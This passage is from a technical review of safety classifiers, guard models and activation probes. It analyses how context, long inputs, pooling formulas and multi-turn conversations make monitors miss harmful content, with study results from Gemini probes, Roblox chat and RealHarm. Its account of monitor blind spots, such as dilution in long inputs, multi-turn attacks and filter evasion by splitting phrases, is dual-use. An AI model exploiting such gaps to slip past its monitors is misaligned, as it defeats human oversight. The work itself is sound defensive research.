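Adding a single passage caused most of the effect, so length is probably not the main cause, except perhaps for Llama Guard 4, whose flip rate was the most sensitive to the number of documents. An unfamiliar format and an unclear target are more likely causes. The added text included an instruction to answer the question using the documents, and that instruction alone could cause flips. Running the same template with no documents would test this.

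Two remedies helped only a little. More reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on responses. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved passages lowered the flip rate for three of the five models on queries and for all five on responses. But for four of the five models, it also raised the share of query flips that were mistakes. A model may not follow an instruction even when it states which text is the target.

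### Retrieved examples with labels

Retrieved material can also include past decisions. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read instructions and context as a language model does but return a probability or a choice instead of text. Each model estimated the probability that a post was offensive, first with the post alone and then with the five most similar posts from the same dataset, each with its correct label. The table shows ROC AUC.

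| Dataset | Laya, post alone | Laya, with examples | Jev, post alone | Jev, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID (tweets) | 0.800 | 0.702 | 0.789 | 0.816 |
| HateXplain (social media posts) | 0.604 | 0.515 | 0.749 | 0.755 |
| ModerationBench (Bluesky posts) | 0.658 | 0.723 | 0.902 | 0.940 |

Laya's score fell from 0.800 to 0.702 on one dataset, and the added text was a set of labelled examples, not a conversation. The same examples helped Jev on the same tweets. Laya also improved on the Bluesky posts, so it can sometimes use examples.

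On OLID, Laya flagged 34 percent of tweets without the examples and 74 percent with them. Its false positive rate, inferred from the published precision and recall, rose from about 20 to 66 percent, while recall rose from 63 to 91 percent. Laya may have reacted to offensive words in the examples, or to the word "offensive" in their labels. Repeating the test with the labels removed, and again with only harmless examples, would help separate these explanations.

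### Low recall on therapy transcripts

In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three moderation systems on 258 transcripts of counselling sessions, 154 high-quality and 104 low-quality. Two of the researchers labelled the transcripts using OpenAI's harm categories. The team also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on mental-health questions and answers. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and safe recall.

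| System | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ShieldGemma | 3% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 9% | 3% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 51% | 35% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged harmful and harmless material at nearly the same rate, so its higher recall is not evidence of better detection. About 90 percent of its flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice. Counsellors give advice as part of their job. The annotators used OpenAI's categories, which do not include specialized advice, so part of the apparent failure is a difference between Llama Guard's policy and OpenAI's.

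The audit shows a mismatch in subject matter and policy. It does not show that context reduces accuracy, because Kim and colleagues did not also run the systems on the same statements without the surrounding conversation. The fine-tuned model's better result is consistent with the idea that training on the right subject helps, although the model still missed about half of the harmful items. The recall figures may also be imprecise, because they match 1, 3, 12 and 18 detections out of 35 harmful items, which would be a small sample.

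### Check the data for shortcuts first

Before editing any inputs, a team should check whether a crude rule can predict the labels in its test data. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) did this for several collections of AI agent records. In one, the average length of the agent's commands separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.91. In another, a lookup table that assigned each software tool its usual label reached an F1 of 0.90, but the score fell to 0.50 on a subject area that had been left out when building the table. Testing on a subject, website or data source absent from training is a good way to expose such rules.

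A rule that predicts the labels is only a warning sign, because the classifier may not use that rule. In the first collection, the researchers found that a language-model monitor still separated attacks from honest work well among records with similar command lengths (AUC 0.90), so it was clearly using more than length.

A test set that removes one shortcut can still contain another. Mishra and colleagues avoided CoSafe's turn-count shortcut by building a test set in which every conversation had three user turns. On this set, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.695 and Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.997. But all 750 harmful conversations came from CoSafe, and all 222 harmless ones came from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. A classifier could score well by recognising which dataset a conversation came from, so Qwen3Guard's result may overstate its ability to detect harm.

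### Change one part of the input at a time

The next step is to edit the inputs and see how the scores change. As in the dilution test, the team should start with harmful and harmless targets whose labels don't depend on context, and keep all versions at about the same length.

| Change | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the target and swap in friendly, neutral and hostile conversations | The score follows the tone of the conversation | Borrowed tone or an unclear target |
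| | The score changes by the same amount in every conversation | Unfamiliar format |
| Show the context alone, with a neutral message such as "Okay" as the target | The score stays about as high as with a harmful target | The classifier is scoring the context |
| Shuffle the earlier turns | The score changes although order is irrelevant to the label | Sensitivity to position, or to an unnatural sequence |
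| Exchange the speaker names throughout | The score changes | A shortcut based on names or roles |
| Move a harmful sentence from the target to an earlier turn | The score hardly changes | Unclear target |
| | The score falls, but stays well above that of a harmless conversation | Borrowed tone |

In the context-alone test, it is better to replace the target message with a neutral one than to delete it. Deleting it puts the last context message in its place, and the classifier may judge that message instead.

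Shuffling can reveal a different problem on targets that do depend on the conversation. "Yes, do it" may be harmful after one question and harmless after another. If a shuffle changes which question the reply answers but the score stays the same, the classifier is probably using the words in the earlier turns and ignoring their order.

In the speaker test, exchanging two arbitrary names throughout the conversation should not change the verdict, but exchanging "user" and "assistant" can change the correct label if the policy treats them differently. An unchanged score doesn't prove that the classifier ignores speakers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that a language model could still infer who was speaking from writing style after the researchers removed the role markers.

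To test for a specific shortcut word, the team can replace it with a synonym in the target, then in the context. A large change in the score in either case suggests that the classifier depends on that word. People who haven't seen the scores should check that the edits haven't changed the correct labels.

Any edit may also change the score for trivial reasons. Demirkiran and Ernstberger controlled for this with a placebo edit that changed only the spacing of the input. They also submitted every version three times, because some models give different answers to identical inputs. The effect of the edit is then

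(average change after the edit) − (average change after the placebo).

The test used 64 agent actions, half safe and half unsafe. When the researchers reworded the tag that marked text from an outside source, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 16 fewer of 192 calls, a drop of 8.3 percentage points. When they replaced the names of the software tools with meaningless ones, its block rate rose by 11.5 points. Both effects remained after they subtracted the placebo effect. The same edits changed the block rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, by 0 and 1 point, so a shortcut in one model may be absent from another.

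Haiku's verdicts changed only on actions labelled safe, and it still blocked every unsafe one. The new tag also described the text more explicitly as untrusted, so some of the change may have been a reasonable response to clearer information. The researchers had no independent check that their edits preserved the labels.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented scores, a classifier flags anything that scores 0.5 or more. The target message is "Nobody on this team can stand you. Just quit", which ends a short, friendly chat about a football team's schedule.

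| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Target alone | 0.84 |
| Target alone, in the dialogue format | 0.81 |
| Target after its real, friendly chat | 0.38 |
| Target after a different friendly chat | 0.41 |
| Target after a hostile chat | 0.83 |
| "See you Monday" after the real, friendly chat | 0.08 |
| "See you Monday" after the hostile chat | 0.76 |
| Target after the real chat with its turns shuffled | 0.39 |
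| Target after the real chat with the names exchanged | 0.37 |
| Insult moved to an earlier turn, "See you Monday" as the target | 0.35 |

The classifier misses the insult when it appears in its original conversation. The dialogue format lowers the score by only 0.03, and the order of the turns and the speaker names make almost no difference. Another friendly chat lowers the score about as much as the original conversation does, so the cause isn't a particular phrase in the original.

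Tone matters much more. The same insult scores 0.41 after a friendly chat and 0.83 after a hostile one. Dilution might explain the low scores after friendly chats, but it can't explain why "See you Monday" scores 0.76 after a hostile chat. In the last row, moving the insult out of the target changes the score only from 0.38 to 0.35, so the classifier barely distinguishes the target from its context and appears to score the chat as a whole.

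The team should therefore mark the target more clearly or encode it separately, retrain the classifier if possible, and repeat the tests. If the insult then scores 0.80 as the target and 0.12 as an earlier turn, the change has worked. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch this insult without retraining, but it would also flag "See you Monday" when it came after someone else's insult.

One example can't establish a pattern, so the team should run the same edits on several hundred targets and report the average change in score, along with recall and the false positive rate for each version.

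### Train on the formats the classifier will meet

If the tests point to an unfamiliar format, the most direct remedy is to train on that format. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and used a language model to rewrite each one as a conversation, as records of a single AI agent, and as records of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned the small Qwen3Guard model on the resulting 8,482 examples, which included the original prompts and responses.

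The method adds a training step that makes the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats more similar, and those of different cases less similar. It also penalises confidence that doesn't match the model's accuracy on the other versions of a case. The table shows F1 in percent on three benchmarks whose formats or policies were not in the training data.

| Version | Agent records | Agent records with a written policy | Interactions with a written policy |
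|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary training on all formats | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| Full method | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| Full method, without conversations | 66.3 | 64.4 | 74.8 |
| Full method, without single-agent records | 62.4 | 60.5 | 73.8 |

Ordinary training on varied formats produced much of the improvement. The full method added more, and F1 on standard prompts and responses changed by about one point at most. So a developer may be able to add new formats without making the classifier worse at its original task.

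Leaving out the conversations made almost no difference, but that isn't a good reason to omit them when building a chat classifier, because none of the three benchmarks was designed to measure performance on ordinary conversations. Two consist of agent records, and the third tests whether a model can follow a new policy. The final F1 scores may also look better than they are, since a program that flagged everything would score 66.7 on a test set that is half unsafe. The new examples covered kinds of harm that are specific to agents, such as acting without approval, so the gains may reflect new subject matter as well as new formats.

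*Defensive M2S* (2026) trains guard models on compressed versions of multi-turn conversations and suggests that compression may remove superficial word patterns while keeping the information needed to judge safety. The swap tests would be a good way to check this, because compression could also obscure who said what.

Developers can also choose training examples that make shortcuts less useful. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a guard model for companion chatbots that learns from pairs of excerpts from the same conversation. One excerpt ends with the chatbot's first harmful reply and is labelled unsafe. The other ends with the chatbot's previous reply and is labelled safe. Both excerpts have the same topic and opening, so neither feature predicts the label.

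The unsafe version still has one extra user message and is always longer than its partner. A classifier could learn to flag provocative user messages or longer conversations instead of harmful replies. Adding a third version, with the same user message followed by a safe reply, would remove both cues.

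## Test monitors that read a model's internal activations

A probe scores every token of a text and then combines the scores into one. In some methods of combining them, the low scores of thousands of harmless tokens can cancel out the high scores of a few harmful ones, so dilution can occur even when the probe has scored the harmful passage correctly.

Companies use probes because they are cheap to run. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only a small calculation. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes for Google's Gemini models, estimate that running their best designs costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a prompted language model.

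### How pooling can hide or expose a passage

The activation at each token is a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for that token. Other probes first pass the activation through a small neural network. Both kinds of probe then pool the token scores into a single score.

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens. A harmful passage of 100 consecutive tokens scores +5 per token, the other 9,900 tokens score −1 each, and the threshold is 0. In the table, *s*(*j*) is the score of token *j*, *n* is the number of tokens and *w* is the window width, here 10 tokens. Attention pooling gives each token a weight *a*(*j*), which the probe computes from the token's activation. The example assumes harmful tokens get 10 times the weight of harmless ones.

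| Pooling | Formula | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σ *s*(*j*) / *n* | −0.94 |
| Attention | Σ *a*(*j*)*s*(*j*) / Σ *a*(*j*) | −0.45 |
| Maximum | largest *s*(*j*) | +5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest value of [*s*(*t*) + … + *s*(*t* + *w* − 1)] / *w* for any starting token *t* | +5 |

The mean is (100 × 5 − 9,900 × 1) / 10,000, or −0.94, so the probe misses the passage. With these token scores, a mean-pooled probe flags a text only if more than a sixth of it is harmful. A wholly harmless text would score −1, so a threshold of −0.97 would separate the two texts. But the scores of real harmless texts probably vary by much more than 0.06, and a threshold that low would flag many of them.

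Attention pooling only delays this problem, as attention does inside guard models. If harmful tokens had 100 times the weight of harmless ones, this text would score +2.0, but a million-token text containing the same passage would score −0.94.

Adding harmless text doesn't lower the maximum score, but a single odd token can cause a false alarm. If one token in a harmless text scored +6, a maximum-pooled probe would flag the text. The rolling mean of that token and nine neighbours at −1 would be −0.3, below the threshold. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced the rolling design for probes. Short windows still produce some false alarms, because a few words can be misleading on their own. An online summary of that work, *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, reports that a probe misclassified a sentence about delivering food through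 an emergency exit as high-stakes.

A monitor can also use only the last token's activation, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. This avoids averaging, but it works only if that activation contains the relevant information from earlier in the text.

### Probes trained on short prompts and tested on very long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash and judged only what users sent. The training set had 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, but no long inputs. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

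The researchers made long harmless inputs by surrounding ordinary coding questions with public code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. They built long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The study's short attacks were all under 10,000 tokens. If the requests inside the long attacks were similarly long, they made up at most about 1 percent of the input, far below the one-sixth that the mean-pooled probe in the example needs.

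The main measure was a weighted average of the error rates on nine test sets:

weighted error = Σ *w*(*i*)*e*(*i*) / Σ *w*(*i*),

where *e*(*i*) is the error rate on test set *i* and *w*(*i*) is its weight. The weight was 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on harmless questions about cybersecurity. The researchers made false alarms on ordinary traffic so costly because real attacks are rare. They also used this measure to choose each probe's threshold on the validation data, which contained no long inputs.

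All figures in the table are percentages. The harmless conversations discuss cybersecurity without becoming malicious.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long input | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 | 2.38 |
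| Attention probe, switched to maximum pooling | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 70.5 | 21.93 |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 | 2.64 |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.1 | 6.6 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4 | 0.2 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4 | 0.2 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 2.21 |

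The mean probe missed 14 percent of short attacks and nearly all long ones. The attention probe missed 10 percent of short attacks and 88 percent of long ones. It flagged none of the 812 harmless long inputs, which contradicts the paper's claim that attention probes suffer from "overtriggering on long contexts", meaning that they raise too many false alarms. The pooling formula also predicts missed attacks.

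Training on long input reduced the attention probe's miss rate from 88 percent to 1.3 percent, so the design can handle long text when trained on it. But training on long input cost 22 times as much as training on short input, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory and the software had to keep moving data in and out.

The probe that the researchers selected for further work achieved nearly the same result without long training data. It has ten attention heads, each with its own learned weights. Each head computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens, and the probe keeps the highest window. For one head, the score is the largest value, over all windows, of

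Σ *a*(*j*)*s*(*j*) / Σ *a*(*j*),

where both sums cover only the 10 tokens in the window. Harmless text elsewhere in the input can't lower this score.

An automated search led to a similar idea. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones, started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Both of the designs that the researchers kept for comparison take a maximum over tokens. It helped that the score guiding the search included errors on long inputs, although the probes themselves trained only on short ones.

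Some of these test sets are small. The reported percentages are consistent with sets of 231 long attacks, 259 multi-turn attacks and 61 harmless conversations. The attention probe missed 203 of the long attacks and the selected probe missed 7, a difference far too large to be chance. AlphaEvolve's probe missed 11, but the difference between 7 and 11 could be chance.

### False alarms and the choice of threshold

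One maximum-pooled probe caught every long attack but flagged 44 percent of harmless long inputs. The researchers had trained it with attention pooling and switched to maximum pooling afterwards, so training had never lowered its highest token scores on harmless text. When they trained with maximum pooling from the start, a version with 10 heads flagged 8 percent of harmless long inputs, but a version with 20 heads flagged 82 percent.

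An operator who tested only long attacks would have chosen one of the worst probes in the study. Any test therefore needs long harmless inputs as well. Short harmless inputs would not have revealed the problem, because the probe that flagged 44 percent of harmless long inputs flagged under 2 percent of ordinary short ones.

A stricter threshold might be enough to repair such a probe. Kramár and colleagues also report results with missed attacks weighted a fifth as heavily, which favours higher thresholds. With this weighting, the same maximum-pooled design flagged only 3.8 percent of harmless long inputs and still missed just 2.2 percent of long attacks. The cost was on short input, where its misses rose from 8 to 24 percent. (The weighting also affected which of the 100 trained versions the researchers kept, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.)

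This suggests using separate thresholds for short and long inputs, which the study did not include. A lower threshold for long inputs might also help the attention probe, since it had no false alarms on those inputs. The paper does not report the ROC AUC that would show how much.

### Comparison with prompted language models

Kramár and colleagues gave three Gemini models a fixed prompt asking them to detect cyber misuse. The smallest, Flash Lite, missed 55 percent of long attacks, while Flash missed 6 percent and Pro missed 13 percent. Flash missed 14 attacks and the selected probe missed 7, a difference that could be due to chance.

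In the paper's main results, one rolling probe had a weighted error of 2.50 percent, higher than Flash's 2.04 and Pro's 2.21, although the paper says this probe outperforms all the language models. When missed attacks count for a fifth as much, the selected probe had a lower error than both models, at 0.88 percent against 0.94 for Pro and 1.32 for Flash. But at that setting it missed 10 percent of long attacks and 39 percent of multi-turn ones.

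The paper's formula gives missed attacks a weight of 5, but the totals in the main results match a weight of 2. Recalculating with a weight of 5 widens Flash's lead over the selected probe from 0.6 to about 1.1 percentage points. Readers choosing between a probe and a language model are therefore better off comparing the separate miss and false positive rates and applying weights that suit their own service.

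### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses a cheap classifier for easy cases and an expensive one for the rest. The version in the Gemini study has a low and a high threshold:

- If the probe's score is at or below the low threshold, the system treats the input as harmless.
- If the score is at or above the high threshold, the system flags the input.
- If the score is in between, a prompted language model decides.

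The researchers set the thresholds by starting with a system that sends every input to the language model. They then gradually let the probe decide the inputs with the lowest and highest scores, at each step choosing the end that adds the least error per call saved. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right about an input that the language model gets wrong.

Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every input. The paper is inconsistent about how often this system calls Flash, giving 8 percent of inputs in one place and about 3 percent in another. The accuracy gain is less certain than the saving because the error bars are wide and the researchers chose the best operating points using test results, which tends to overstate performance slightly.

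Cascades help most when the two classifiers make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models, found that the errors of a probe and a separate language-model classifier were more independent than those of two language-model classifiers. Its combined system could resist attacks better than a small language-model classifier alone, using a hundredth of the computing power. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company also starts with probes when it monitors its internal use of AI, followed by a model-based reviewer and then an investigative agent.

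A cascade cannot correct a miss if the probe's score is below the low threshold, because the language model never receives that input. Pooling therefore matters even when a strong language model is available. In the example with 10,000 tokens, the mean-pooled probe scored the text at −0.94, so a system that sent only inputs scoring between −0.5 and +2 to the language model would not send it. To check for such misses, an operator can send a random sample of low-scoring long inputs to the language model and count how many it flags.

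### Multi-turn attacks remained difficult

The selected probe missed 3 percent of long attacks but 26 percent of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts harmlessly and becomes malicious over several turns. Training on long input lowered the attention probe's miss rate from 88 to 1.3 percent on long attacks, but only from 36 to 29 percent on multi-turn attacks.

A long attack contains a complete harmful request surrounded by code, so a probe can detect it from a few tokens. In a multi-turn attack, the harm may become clear only when the turns are read together. A 10-token window can still reflect earlier turns, but only if the monitored model represents the connection between turns in a form the probe can read. The training set's 41 multi-turn attacks may also have been too few for the probe to learn from.

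Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 percent of multi-turn attacks, about half as many as the selected probe. But it also flagged 20 percent of the harmless conversations, compared with 11 percent for the probe, so part of its advantage may come from being more likely to flag anything about cybersecurity. The maximum-pooled probe was more extreme, missing under 3 percent of multi-turn attacks but flagging 70 percent of the harmless conversations.

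Anthropic had earlier proposed a probe that computes a moving average of token scores, weighted toward recent tokens, and takes its highest value. In the Gemini study, this design missed 2 percent of long attacks and 5 percent of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 14 percent of harmless long inputs and 75 percent of harmless conversations. No probe or prompted model in the study had low rates of both kinds of error on conversations.

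### Probes that learn where the harm is

The Gemini probes gave one verdict for each input. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to locate harm within long records of AI agents at work. They used 52,387 conversations with a median length of about 18,600 tokens. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labelled more than a million of them as harmful or harmless.

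Their probe is recurrent, meaning it keeps a small, fixed-size memory and updates it at every token. Unlike a probe that takes an average, it can learn what to keep and discard. They compared it with a probe that scores each token separately, a probe that uses attention to pool everything so far, and several language models. They set thresholds so that each classifier flagged at most 5 percent of harmless conversations in the validation data. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates below 10 percent, rescaled so that chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1.

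| Classifier | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Partial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 0.884 |
| Per-token probe | 83.3% | 8.7% | 0.835 |
| Attention-pooled probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 0.786 |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 72.7% | 7.2% | 0.781 |

Attention pooling had the highest false positive rate and a lower partial AUC than scoring each token separately, probably because it averages over the whole conversation so far. One harmful request can keep the score high during the refusal that follows, and a long harmless opening can keep the score low when harm begins.

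When the classifiers only had to decide whether a conversation contained any harm, the differences between them nearly disappeared. The recurrent probe caught 94 percent of harmful conversations, and the other three classifiers in the table each caught about 93 percent. This agrees with the Gemini result that an attention probe can handle long input after being trained on long input. The choice of pooling matters more when the training examples are short or when the operator needs to know where the harm is.

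The training labels affected how well a probe located harm even more than its architecture did. Alfano and colleagues trained the same recurrent architecture with one label per conversation instead of one per chunk. In one matched pair of runs, the partial AUC for harmful requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641, while the score for whole conversations rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.958. A probe can therefore score very well on whole conversations but be poor at identifying the harmful turn.

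The comparison with language models probably favours the probe. It was trained on labels from the same process as the test labels, while the language models had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. On a separate test of single cybersecurity requests, all three language models had a higher partial AUC (0.877 to 0.893) than the recurrent probe (0.867).

Context still affected the recurrent probe. It flagged 21 percent of chunks labeled harmless in conversations that contained harm elsewhere, but only 0.8 percent of chunks in wholly harmless conversations. Some of these flags may be correct, because when the researchers inspected the chunks labeled harmless, many appeared to contain harm. The rest could be errors caused by harmful text nearby.

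Probes and language models also became less accurate at detection as the number of preceding tokens grew. The recurrent probe had the best estimated score at every length. Alfano and colleagues caution that later chunks differ in content from earlier ones, so length may not be the only cause. Only 29 conversations in this analysis had chunks with more than 128,000 tokens before them.

### Find out whether pooling is the cause

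Many probes score every token, so a missed passage is easier to diagnose than with a guard model. The operator can repeat the dilution test and compare the harmful passage's token scores with and without the harmless text.

| Token scores in the passage | Pooled score | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stay high | Falls below the threshold | Pooling |
| Fall | Falls below the threshold | The surrounding text has changed the activations, or the probe does not recognise them in this setting |
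| Stay high | Stays high, but harmless long inputs also score high | The threshold or pooling is too sensitive for long input |

If pooling is the cause, the operator can try other pooling formulas on the saved scores without rerunning the monitored model. For attention pooling, the software must also save the attention weights. These trials can quickly identify promising designs, but the chosen design still needs its own training run and a new threshold before use, as the maximum-pooled Gemini probe shows.

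If the token scores themselves fall, changing the formula is unlikely to be enough, and the probe probably needs training examples with harmful passages inside longer text. Tests should place the harmful passage at the start, middle and end of the input, because text after the passage cannot change its activations in a model that processes text from left to right. If the token scores fall only when the added text comes before the passage, that text is affecting how the monitored model represents the passage.

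## Keep earlier turns when the harm is spread across them

A classifier that judges the target alone can't be misled by the rest of the conversation, but it misses any harm that depends on several messages. In some attempts to manipulate a chatbot, and in the grooming of children, every message can look acceptable while the sequence is harmful. Chunking can also make such cases undetectable if the pieces are too small. Even the best probe in the Gemini study missed far more multi-turn attacks than long ones. A team that expects this kind of harm has to keep the earlier turns in some form and limit the errors those turns cause.

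### Harm that no single message contains

Suppose someone asks a chatbot where a certain person works, then which gym is near that office, and later what time the person usually posts from the gym. Each answer may be public, but together they tell a stalker where to wait. Mishra and colleagues call failures of this type "conversational risk accumulation". Let *g*(*i*) be the score that a turn-level classifier gives to turn *i*, and let τ be its threshold. A conversation fits their definition if it is harmful as a whole, if

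max *g*(*i*) < τ,

so that no turn is flagged, and if a classifier that uses the history can detect the harm. The definition is relative to a particular turn-level classifier, so a conversation that fits it for a weak model may not fit it for a stronger one.

Harm can be spread across a conversation in several ways. A user may split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, wear down the chatbot's refusals, or collect separate facts about one person. A conversation may also move gradually from an innocent purpose to a harmful one, or contain misleading instructions that affect answers many turns later. Lowering the classifier's flagging threshold, τ, is a poor remedy because it would also flag many people who ask about gyms for ordinary reasons.

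Similar patterns occur between people. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026) recorded about 2 million chat messages on public servers of four games on Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with children. They recorded the chat after Roblox's automatic filter had masked any text it classified as unsafe, so any harm still visible had got past the filter.

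The researchers divided the messages into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each. They wanted blocks long enough to show who was answering whom and how a person's intentions developed, but short enough for people to review and for a language model to process without neglecting the middle. They did not compare 50 lines with other lengths. The study's totals imply that the average block covers between half a minute and two minutes, depending on which of the study's two accounts of the recording time is right. A block that short can show one player asking for another's address, but not a relationship that develops over weeks.

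The language model gpt-oss-120b made the first selection. On 2,000 conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, it caught 71 percent of the unsafe ones, but only 31 percent of its flags were correct. The researchers reviewed 440 of the conversations that it confidently labelled unsafe in the full collection and confirmed that 322 were unsafe. They sampled by type of harm and stopped when no new patterns appeared, so these numbers don't measure how common each type is.

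The researchers confirmed grooming in 54 of the 80 conversations they reviewed for it. In one, two players went from friendly remarks to a description of the cars outside a home, then to a request for the address and a wish to meet that day. The filter had masked one line, but the rest made the purpose clear. Other players evaded the filter by splitting a masked phrase across several lines, the most common method among 94 users whose messages the researchers examined.

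In the study, Roblox's filter missed harm that a reader of the conversation could see, but we can't tell how much a 50-line window improves detection because the researchers did not run the same language model on single lines. Some of the missed messages were harmful on their own, such as misspelled swear words, and a better message-level filter could catch those.

Kaushik and colleagues recommend judging conversations instead of messages, but warn that doing so continuously for millions of users may cost too much. They suggest doing it only for users whose messages the filter has already masked many times. A small group of users accounted for most of the masked messages, so this would focus the effort well, but it would miss a careful groomer who never triggers the filter.

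### Moderation systems on real chatbot failures

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing moderation systems would have caught real failures of deployed chatbots. They reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and found 68 with enough published text to use. For each, they made a safe version by rewriting the chatbot's replies and leaving the user's messages unchanged.

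If a system accepted conversations, the researchers replayed each one turn by turn, as if live. If it accepted only single messages, they submitted every user and chatbot message and counted the conversation as flagged if the system flagged any of them. For the safe versions, however, they submitted only the chatbot's replies, because some of the users' messages were themselves offensive.

This difference favours message-level systems. When a user asks an offensive question, flagging the question counts as a detection in the harmful version but can't count as a false alarm in the safe one. In real use, the system would flag the question both times. It would be fairer to count only flags on the chatbot's replies in both versions.

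The next table covers the ten moderation systems and the three general language models that the researchers prompted to act as moderators. The false positive rates come from the published counts, because the paper's column with that name gives the share of flags that were wrong.

| System | Failures caught | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 12% | 0% |
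| ShieldGemma | 35% | 18% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 43% | 18% |
| Mistral's moderation service | 43% | 28% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 49% | 1% |
| Granite Guardian | 50% | 25% |
| Lakera | 56% | 49% |
| LangChain's evaluator | 69% | 12% |
| LLM Guard | 76% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 75% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 88% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 90% | 7% |

The three general models judged the whole conversation, while the ten moderation systems judged single messages or at most the last turn. The extra context may not fully explain the general models' better results, because their prompt also listed the study's own ten categories of harm, including misinformation and replies that embarrass the company. Misinformation made up more than a third of the incidents, and most moderation systems aren't designed to detect it. To isolate the effect of context, the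 researchers could have given the general models the same categories and only the last message. Le Jeune and colleagues also caution that 68 incidents are too few for a quantitative benchmark.

### The cost of rereading the conversation

The simplest way to keep earlier turns is to give the classifier the full transcript after every turn. If each of *n* turns adds *L* tokens, the classifier reads

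*L* + 2*L* + … + *nL* = *Ln*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. For 20 turns of 100 tokens, that is 21,000 tokens. A window of the last five turns needs 9,000, and a system that reads each turn only once needs 2,000. Software can reduce the cost of rereading by saving its earlier calculations, but the classifier still has to find the harm in an ever longer text. Researchers have tried three alternatives: compressing the conversation, keeping a running state, and updating a risk score from a few measured signals.

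### Compress the conversation

*Defensive M2S* trains guard models on shortened conversations. ("M2S" stands for "multi-turn to single-turn".) The method has four steps:

1. Remove the chatbot's replies.
2. Put the user's messages into one text, as a bulleted list, a numbered list or something that looks like Python code.
3. Fine-tune a guard model on these texts, each labelled safe or unsafe.
4. Compress every new conversation in the same way before asking the model for a verdict.

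On SafeDialBench, a set of 2,037 multi-turn attacks, compression cut the average input for Qwen3Guard from 3,231 tokens to 173. Training on 779 conversations took 169,000 tokens instead of 15.7 million. About half of the 15.7 million went to generating chatbot replies for the training data, and the rest went to training on every partial version of each conversation. A team that already has the replies and trains on each conversation once would save far fewer tokens.

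The table shows recall in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

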